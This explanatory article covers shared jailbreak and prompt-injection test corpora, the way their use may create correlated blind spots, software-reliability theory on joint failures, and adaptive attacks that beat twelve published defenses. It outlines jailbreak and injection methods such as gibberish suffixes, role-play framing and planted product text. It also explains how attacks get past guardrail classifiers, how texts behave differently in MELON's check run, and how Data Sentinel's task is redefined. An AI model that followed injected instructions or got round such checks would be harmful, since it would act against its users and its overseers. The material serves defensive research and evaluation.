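# Shared attack test sets and correlated blind spots in AI defenses

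## What shared attack test sets are and how a common blind spot could arise

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests. Users find ways around the refusals, and outsiders insert instructions into the documents and web pages that the models read. Organizations that build or use the models therefore attack their own systems before someone else does, and many take the attacks from collections that anyone can download. Such a collection, called an attack corpus, is a fixed, reusable set of attack prompts or templates. It is free to copy and produces a score that other people recognize.

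A deployer is an organization that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it built the model. If many deployers test against the same attacks, their defenses may stop little besides those attacks, and one new attack may then work on all of them. This worry combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others: that a defense overfits, meaning it does well on the test examples by relying on features that do not carry over to new cases; that many defenses fail together; and that shared testing is the reason they do.

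### Attacks, defenses and scores

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a film magazine's chatbot might be trained never to give away endings, but reveal one when a reader asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother remembers the last scene of a thriller. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Instructions hidden in data that the model reads make it act against the user's purpose. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. The user asks for 20 apples in a shopping cart, but after an attacker interferes, the agent adds 10 bananas. An attacker might do this with a line of text in a product description.

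The magazine could add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. It would check each draft reply and block any that gave away the ending. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that filtering was already the most widely used defense in production.

Testers sum up their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

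ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here the attack method g produces N test prompts, and f_T(xᵢ) is the target model's reply to the i-th prompt, cut off after T tokens (word fragments). y is the behavior the attacker wants, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits that behavior and 0 otherwise. If the film chatbot reveals an ending in response to 12 of 100 prompts, the ASR is 12%.

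The choice of judge makes a large difference. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. A rule that looks for set phrases matched the experts' majority vote 56% of the time, while the language model Llama-3-70B matched it 90.7% of the time. With phrase-matching judges, changing the cutoff T could also move the ASR by up to 30%.

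A static test uses attacks that are fixed in advance and do not change with the defense. In an adaptive attack, somebody designs or revises the attack against the particular defense. For example, a reader is attacking adaptively if they notice that the magazine's filter looks for the word "ending" and ask how the story wraps up instead.

A defense can score well against a fixed set of attacks and still fail against others. Chao and colleagues replayed stored attacks against Vicuna, an open model, after adding a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. The filter cut the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of near-gibberish to a request, from 80% to 3%. It cut the success rate of another attack, which combines a hand-tuned template with random search, only from 89% to 88%. A deployer who tested the filter only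 on GCG strings would have thought it excellent. Chao and colleagues warn that replaying stored attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and researchers have since broken many published defenses by adapting their attacks to them.

### Four public corpora and their common ancestry

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure how well GCG worked. It contained 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce word for word and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as short instructions. According to Mao and colleagues, later updates brought the totals to 574 strings and 520 behaviors. Other researchers mostly reuse the 520 behaviors.

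When these instructions were sent on their own, GPT-3.5 complied in 1.8% of cases and GPT-4 in 8%. To work more often, they have to be wrapped using an attack method, such as a gibberish suffix or a role-play. Two deployers may therefore share the requests, the wrappings, or both. Because a jailbreak defense has to recognize a harmful request despite its wrapping, two teams that use AdvBench with different attack methods have less in common than the shared name suggests.

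HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviors: 200 standard ones, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a background passage and 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues modeled the standard behaviors on the form and themes of AdvBench and the dataset from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, though this does not mean they copied individual lines. Andy Zou and Zifan Wang worked on all three datasets. HarmBench reserves 410 of its behaviors for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defense on them or on behaviors with the same meaning. The test behaviors are public, so the rule depends on people following it.

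JailbreakBench, which appeared two months later, took 18 of its 100 harmful behaviors from AdvBench and 27 from the Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench. The other 55 are original. The benchmark also archives finished attack prompts, so a tester can reuse the jailbreak text around a request as well as the request itself.

The borrowed behaviors mostly proved easier to elicit. The random-search attack succeeded against GPT-4 on 73% of the original behaviors, 81% of those from the challenge and HarmBench, and 89% of those from AdvBench. If OpenAI had fitted its model to AdvBench by then, one would expect the AdvBench behaviors to be harder to elicit. This evidence is thin, since a single AdvBench item changes the rate by over five points, and Chao and colleagues attribute the differences to an uneven mix of topics. Attack designers had also practiced on AdvBench and may have overfitted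 their attacks to it.

WildJailbreak, the largest of the four, is mainly training material. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, had GPT-4 write plain harmful requests, and used language models to rewrite each request with two to seven of the tactics. They also added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, for a total of about 262,000 prompts and responses. The prompts are new, but Jiang and colleagues tested their attack method on 159 of HarmBench's standard behaviors and used HarmBench's judge.

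Their training experiment shows that a model can do well on plain requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned the open model Llama 2 on general data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The version trained on only WildJailbreak's plain requests and their harmless counterparts had an ASR of 1.9% on HarmBench's direct requests, but 57.5% on WildJailbreak jailbreaks kept out of training. The version trained on all the parts had ASRs of 3.1% and 1.7%. Anyone choosing by the HarmBench figure alone would have picked the first version, despite its much higher ASR on jailbreaks. Even the better version had an ASR of 14% on an older set of hand-written jailbreak templates, so part of its advantage was specific to the kind of attack it had trained on.

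All four corpora concern jailbreaks. Prompt injection has test sets of its own, of which AgentDojo is among the best known.

### What the testing tools run by default

Many testers never handle a corpus directly, because open tools package the attacks for them. One such tool is NVIDIA's *garak*, a free scanner that the company maintains with outside contributors. It organizes its attacks into "probes", and the garak project counts more than 190 of them. They are a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive probes, and they cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and faults such as data leakage. According to garak's *Getting Started*, a scan runs every probe unless the user narrows the selection. Two deployers who accept the defaults of the same release therefore share most of a test, though neither chose it. Some may share it indirectly through other products, since NVIDIA says that many companies have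 built products on garak.

Other tools leave more to the tester. With Microsoft's PyRIT, testers assemble their own combination of prompts, attack strategies and scoring. The open-source tool promptfoo uses a language model to write attacks based on a description of the application. Two companies can both use PyRIT, or both use promptfoo, and still send quite different prompts, so a tool's popularity is weak evidence that its users run the same test.

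### How common the sharing is

AdvBench is common but not universal among researchers. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) counted 11 ways of measuring attack success rate (ASR) in the literature up to mid-2024. Four used AdvBench or a part of it, and eight used their own datasets (one used both). A year later, Mao and colleagues compiled a table of 40 results, 26 of which used AdvBench. The two counts do not establish a trend, because the second is of results and includes several attack methods more than once. Newer datasets also spread quickly. Two months after releasing JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues listed ten works that used some part of it, including a paper proposing a defense and Google's report on Gemini 1.5.

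Test sets with different names can also overlap. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. A deployer who runs three corpora for variety may therefore be running some of the same prompts three times.

Developers' own reports look different. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024. Sixteen reported some safety result, and 11 of those 16 used private data. Together, the 29 releases used only 14 open datasets, and the two most popular test for common falsehoods and social bias, not resistance to attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern among seven newer models. Most entries for HarmBench, StrongREJECT (another jailbreak test) and similar benchmarks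 were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine tests listed. Developers also test internally, and the empty entries don't show which prompts they use. Still, there is little public evidence that leading developers are all refining their models against AdvBench.

Some developers train their models on public test sets. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how the team behind K2, an open model, had six annotators write about 1,200 prompts for safety training and then added two public datasets with roughly 12,000 entries. The larger one, ToxicChat, is designed to evaluate moderation systems. HarmBench came with a method for training models against automated attacks, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it "especially valuable for iterative safety training". Chao and colleagues likewise hope that developers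 will train on their archive of attacks. Training on these prompts is sensible, but it makes them unreliable as a test of the resulting model.

All these figures describe researchers and model developers. There appears to be no census of deployers, so it is unknown how many banks, hospitals or software firms test with AdvBench, run garak on its default settings or rely on a supplier who does so. Any claim that "everyone" uses the same attacks is therefore a guess when applied to deployers.

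### Why reuse is attractive

It is a reasonable guess, because reusing existing attacks is easier than creating new ones. K2's developers downloaded about ten times as many prompts as their annotators wrote. Generating new attacks can also take a lot of computing power, which replaying stored ones avoids. *WildTeaming at Scale* estimates that GCG needs about 15 hours on a high-end processor to produce 30 candidate attacks for a single request.

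Researchers themselves argue for shared test sets because they make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation setups in earlier papers and judged their results essentially incomparable. Röttger and colleagues also ask for more standardization. Specialists have complained about too little sharing at least as strongly as about too much.

A company that has to give a buyer or an auditor evidence of its defenses, but lacks the staff and money to invent attacks, will also find a recognized benchmark score convenient. In a survey of businesses that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 36% of respondents said their practice was influenced by ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and 33% named the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. Respondents also named gaps in knowledge (59%) and budget (48%) as obstacles to responsible use. These figures are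 consistent with companies using benchmark scores for this reason, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Four links and a rival explanation

Shared test sets can cause a shared failure only if deployers use the same tests, their defenses overfit to those tests, those defenses have the same remaining weaknesses, and attackers exploit them. Each step needs its own evidence, and the overall case is no stronger than the least supported step.

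The evidence on whether deployers use the same tests is patchy. A developer can overfit to a shared test set without cheating, by training on it, choosing the guardrail that scores best on it, or patching the particular attacks that become famous. Chao and colleagues suspect safety patches in two cases. A popular jailbreak template that worked on 90% of behaviors with Vicuna worked on none with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After they released their archived GCG attacks, the success rate of those attacks on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, from 47% for GPT-3.5. We can't tell from these numbers whether OpenAI fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those strings, which would be overfitting.

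Gaps in a shared corpus lead to common weaknesses more directly than overfitting does. Two defenses can overfit the same corpus through different accidental features and then fail on different new attacks, but everyone who relies on the corpus will miss whatever it leaves out. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 are in English only, so a weakness in, say, Swahili could survive testing at many companies. Attackers can download the corpora as easily as defenders can, and see what the defenders are likely to have checked.

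A correlated blind spot is a kind of attack that many defenses miss together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two defenses each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack 1% of the time. A higher rate means the failures are correlated, but it does not show why. Even defenses that never shared a test set can have correlated failures, because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and neither defense misses any of them, while the other half are hard and each defense independently misses a fifth of them. Each defense still misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss the same attack 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, twice the independent rate.

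The rival explanation is partly that some attacks are hard for everyone to defend against, and partly that the models are alike, built by similar methods from similar text and sometimes from one another's output. The paper that introduced AdvBench contains evidence for this explanation. Zou and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models not used in the optimization. They counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, and reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4. AdvBench was not yet public, so no developer could have overfitted to it. The rate on Claude 2 was only 2.1%, which suggests that language models do not necessarily have this weakness.

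Joint failure alone, then, does not show that shared tests are the cause. A better experiment would compare several defenses around the same model, some tested by their builders on a common corpus and others each tested on a separate one, using attacks that none of them had seen. If the defenses tested on the common corpus were more likely to miss the same attacks as one another, the shared corpus would be the cause of the difference.

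## Separately built programs that pass the same tests: the software reliability experiments

Software engineers have studied joint failure since the 1980s because some hoped to build very safe systems by avoiding it. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same task without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million, so combining fairly ordinary programs could produce an extremely reliable system. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg.

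These experiments closely parallel AI defenses. A program corresponds to a deployer's defense, a test suite corresponds to an attack corpus, and an input that makes the program fail corresponds to an attack that gets through.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately built programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which an earlier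 experiment had helped clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

Every student received the same 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Shared testing can therefore explain little of what they found.

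They ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs, which they equated to about twenty years of operation, and compared the 241 values in each output with those from a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, then under independence

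P(no program fails) = P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = Σ pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ)

P(two or more fail) = P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the failure rates they observed, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP₂₊) / √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊))

where K is the number of joint failures and n the number of inputs. It came to 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have sufficed to reject independence at the 99% level.

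About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved students from both universities, so teaching or conversation among students at one university is unlikely to explain them.

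### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that its programs were small and written by students using casual methods, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined experiment at UCLA had found hardly any identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a much lower rate than UCLA's earlier experiments had published, and that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. The team behind the newer UCLA experiment had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, and the team had published no test of independence. The experiment's specification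 ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Knight and Leveson added that a group including one of their critics had tested for independence in a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and, like them, had rejected it.

The reply argues convincingly that independence can't be assumed, but it doesn't establish how large the correlation would be in other software. Knight and Leveson tested programs that averaged 554 lines and were all written for one task, and they said the result might not extend beyond that task.

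The critics expected systematic testing to remove related faults. Knight and Leveson answered that, in a later study of eight programs, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggested that this was because the people who write tests are likely to make the same common mistakes as programmers. If the same holds for jailbreaks, an attack corpus will tend to have the fewest examples of the attacks that defenses are worst at stopping.

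### Why isolated teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written in complete isolation can have correlated failures. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Now draw two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that might come up, this gives

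P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the earlier example of two defenses that each miss 10% of attacks, the variance is 0.01, which accounts for the extra percentage point of joint failure.

Small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter a great deal to a system that needs to be very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case where the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because the inputs vary in difficulty, it takes 17 programs.

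Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs built by deliberately different methods, for example in different languages or with different testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the extreme case, programs built by method A fail only on one half of the attacks and programs built by method B only on the other half, so no attack beats both. With forced diversity, two programs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

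*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found too little public data to say whether diverse software made systems more reliable than the same effort spent in other ways would have. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Contact between teams can make each program less likely to fail but the remaining failures more likely to coincide (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*), and so can shared tests.

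### What a shared test suite adds

Popov and Littlewood (2004) added testing to the model in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. In their version, a developer runs a program on a test suite T and repairs the program when it fails. They assume at first that the developer notices every failure, and that each repair removes all the faults that caused the failure and adds no new ones.

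Let ξ(x,T) be the probability that a randomly drawn program, after testing and repair with suite T, still fails on input x. This probability varies with T because only some suites contain tests that expose the relevant fault.

Suppose first that two developers draw separate suites, T₁ and T₂, independently. Their programs then have no common influence, so the probabilities multiply:

P(both fail on x) = E[ξ(x,T₁)] × E[ξ(x,T₂)] = (E[ξ])²

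Now suppose that both use the same suite T. For any given suite, the two programs are still independent draws, and both fail with probability ξ(x,T)². But a suite that is poor at exposing this fault is poor for both developers. Averaging over the suites they might have used gives

P(both fail on x) = E[ξ²] = (E[ξ])² + Var(ξ)

The shared suite raises the joint failure rate by the variance of ξ over suites. The increase is zero only if every suite is equally effective against x. Its maximum is 0.25, when half the suites remove the failure from every program and the other half remove it from none.

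Averaging over inputs as well makes it possible to separate the two explanations for joint failure. Write ζ(x) for the average of ξ(x,T) over suites, which is the difficulty that remains after typical testing. With a shared suite,

P(both fail) = (E[ζ])² + Var(ζ) + E[Var_T(ξ)]

The first term is joint failure by chance. The second arises because some inputs stay harder than others whatever the test suite, so it would remain even with separate suites. Only the third comes from sharing a suite. Observing how often two defenses fail together gives only the sum of the three.

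In the derivation, testing never makes a program worse on any input, and repairing a fault also helps on untested inputs that trigger it, so there is no overfitting.

### A worked example

Suppose a suite has a 60% chance of covering some family of attacks, such as requests disguised as crossword clues. A defense fails against an attack from this family 5% of the time if its suite covered the family and 50% of the time if it didn't. These numbers are invented to make the size of the effect easy to see.

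Each deployer fails with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23, whether or not others use the same suite. With separate suites, two deployers both fail with probability 0.23² = 0.0529. With a shared suite, the figure is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1015. The difference, 0.0486, is the variance of ξ. With ten deployers the contrast is far greater:

| Outcome | Separate suites | One shared suite |
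|---|---|---|
| A given deployer fails | 23% | 23% |
| Two given deployers both fail | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| At least one of ten fails | 93% | 64% |
| At least five of ten fail | 5.7% | 25% |
| All ten fail | about 4 in 10 million | about 4 in 10,000 |

In both cases, an average of 2.3 of the ten deployers fail. Sharing a suite makes failures more likely to happen together here, but it also makes it more likely that no deployer fails. Sharing is worse only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread out, as they might if ten banks lost their defenses on the same day.

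Popov and Littlewood note that if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, both developers may do better to run both suites. In the example, a family escapes both suites with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Each deployer then fails 12.2% of the time and both fail 4.2% of the time, and both rates are lower than with separate suites. The penalty for sharing applies when the amount of testing per deployer stays the same.

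Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, found a similar pattern by counting faults instead of failing inputs. Suppose 10% of each program's faults also occur in the other, and testing removes 90% of each program's faults. If common tests remove the same faults from both programs, about 10% of the remaining faults will still be shared. If each program loses its faults at random, only about 1% will be. On this model, shared testing need not make the programs more alike, but it doesn't reduce their similarity as random removal would.

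These results are about models, and neither paper measured the effect of a shared test suite on real programs. Bishop proposed measuring it with the many thousands of programs submitted to programming contests. Popov and Littlewood considered it an open question whether anyone could estimate the variances in practice.

The example also assumes that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker who can read a public suite can choose attacks from a family it omits. Each deployer who relied on that suite then fails 50% of the time, two fail together 25% of the time, and all ten fail about once in 1,000 attacks. If the ten had used ten different public suites, the attacker could still look up a gap for each of them, but the probability that all ten suites omit a given family would be only 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Targeting a gap in every suite would therefore usually take several attacks instead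 of one. Keeping a shared suite secret would make its gap harder to target, but the deployers would still have that gap in common.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification and 15 examples to five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, running 23 models between them. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. Forty-eight passed a 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

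Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, far more than the 115 or so expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20). That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986, but the ratio depends heavily on which programs are included. Among the Pascal programs alone, the ratio was 155.

Changing the tool or the language often did not change which inputs caused failures. Both programs failed at least once in 158 pairs of programs from different tools, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points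 form an obtuse triangle.

Some of this is presumably due to difficulty of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described, since the circle conditions are hard to get right. But the models were also trained on much of the same text, and some belong to the same family. Ron and colleagues list both as confounders, and their experiment can't separate the effects of either from those of difficulty. The experiment does show that using products from several companies doesn't guarantee different weaknesses.

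Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

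### Where AI defenses depart from the model

Popov and Littlewood's first assumption, that repairs are complete, is doubtful for language models. A developer may block the exact prompts in a corpus but not reworded versions. Suppose that covering a family lowers the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Each deployer then fails 44% of the time instead of 23%, but sharing a suite raises the joint failure rate only from 19.4% to 19.6%. Overfitting to the prompts can therefore weaken the link between shared tests and joint failure, because sharing a suite matters much only when the suite works well.

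That changes if a patch creates a new weakness, which the model rules out. Popov and Littlewood suggest that common mistakes, such as wrong instructions sent to every team, could be modeled as a shared "test" that makes all the programs fail on certain inputs. A popular but flawed set of safety training data might have this effect.

In the model, each program also either always fails on an input or never does. A chatbot may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, so attackers can keep trying. Suppose that repeated attempts always succeed against attack families the suite omitted, while the success rate against covered families stays at 5%. All ten deployers fail together 40% of the time with a shared suite, but only about 0.02% of the time with separate ones.

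Separate test suites are also rarely independent, because public corpora borrow from one another. The result for two deployers who use different corpora will therefore often fall between the values given by the two formulas.

AI defenses probably differ most from Popov and Littlewood's programs in how they are created. The programs are independent draws before testing begins, whereas many deployers start from the same few models. If two deployers run the same guardrail with the same settings, any input that reliably beats one will beat the other, whether or not they tested it on the same corpus. Shared tests can add to joint failure only where deployers make their own choices, such as which product to use, what instructions to give it or how to train it further.

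A common model can also affect the tests. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. If b(x) is the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the tester misses it, the flaw escapes with probability

E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Ghanem argues that the covariance will tend to be larger when both systems come from the same model or learned from similar data. He proposes measuring this by dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Nobody has yet measured the effect across building, defending and testing together, though there is evidence that language models' errors are correlated. The concern also applies to attack corpora that language models help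 to write, such as WildJailbreak. Two deployers could each generate a new corpus with the same model and both leave out the same attacks, even if the corpora had no prompts in common.

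## Twelve published defenses retested by attackers who adapt

Researchers can test how far Popov and Littlewood's assumption of complete repairs holds for AI defenses by taking a defense that does well against a fixed set of attacks and having someone attack it again, adapting after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with twelve published defenses. The developers of most of these defenses had reported an ASR near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the twelve.

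### The four families of defense

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a string, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

Another three defenses retrain the model. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions that appear in data, and Circuit Breakers trains it so that starting to produce harmful text disrupts its internal processing.

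Four of the twelve defenses are guardrail classifiers: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary. The other three are small language models of the same type, fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on the attacker not knowing something. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and the untrusted text, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a neutral one the second time. If the agent takes any of the same actions both times, the data probably contains an injection.

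Nasr and colleagues attacked eight of the defenses in scenarios from AgentDojo, the prompt injection test set. They used HarmBench for RPO and Circuit Breakers, and two other collections for StruQ and Data Sentinel. They left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their success against all twelve defenses is therefore not an attack success rate for AI defenses in general.

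### How the attackers searched

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, runs them against the defended system, scores the results, and uses the most promising candidates to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

The gradient method, which is the idea behind GCG, uses the target model's internals to work out which word fragments to swap. The researchers tried it only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacker model has five rounds to improve a text and receives the target's reply and a score after each. It goes through 32 such sessions per test case, and training then shifts it toward whatever scored best.

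The search method needs no training. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidate attacks, eight at a time, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The algorithm keeps a varied pool of candidates so that it doesn't use all its queries refining one idea. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

The fourth method was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, some with a defense and some without. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which gave people a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

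The automated attacks had unusually good feedback. Against the guardrail classifiers, the search received the classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the score showed when a rejected text had nearly passed. Some of the reinforcement learning attacks also used the probabilities that the target model assigned to particular words.

### The results

For the AgentDojo defenses, Nasr and colleagues compared the search with a fixed attack template from the test set. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro with each defense added, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The adaptive figure is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one text that worked. They tested Circuit Breakers with the reinforcement learning attack instead.

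| Defense | ASR its developers reported | Fixed attack in the retest | Adaptive attack in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | about 1% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | about 1% | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | — | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | — | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | — | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | — | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | — | 0% | 89% |
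| Circuit Breakers | — | — | 100% |

Adaptation explains only part of the gap between the published figures and the retest results. Spotlighting had a published attack success rate of about 1%, but in the retest the ready-made template already worked in 28% of scenarios, compared with 30% when there was no defense. A published score may depend heavily on which model the developers used for testing. PIGuard and MELON show the effect of adaptation more clearly, since both blocked the template every time but failed against the adaptive search in most scenarios.

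PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other guardrail classifiers, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defense. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine workplace notices, and a classifier can't block those without also blocking a lot of harmless mail.

With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the template never worked, even without a defense, so every defense would have earned the same perfect score on a fixed test. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Spotlighting and PIGuard therefore gave this model partial protection that the fixed test could not have detected.

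The defenses that rely on secrets failed. The search got past MELON without a description of the defense, and it did better when given one. It then found texts that had one effect in the real run and another in the check. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the model still repeated the key.

Human participants collectively beat every challenge in the competition. On the 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

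### Earlier retests of image classifiers

The same thing had happened earlier with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting such images and defeated all ten.

Two of these methods used a neural network trained on stored adversarial examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, the networks caught at least 98% of new examples when the attacker ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then optimized the attack to fool the detector too. The new attack succeeded every time and altered the images only about 10% more than before.

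A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the defenses scrambled or hid the gradient, which made the classifier's weakness hard to find but did not remove it. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially by replacing the part that hid the gradient with a smooth approximation or by averaging over the defense's randomness.

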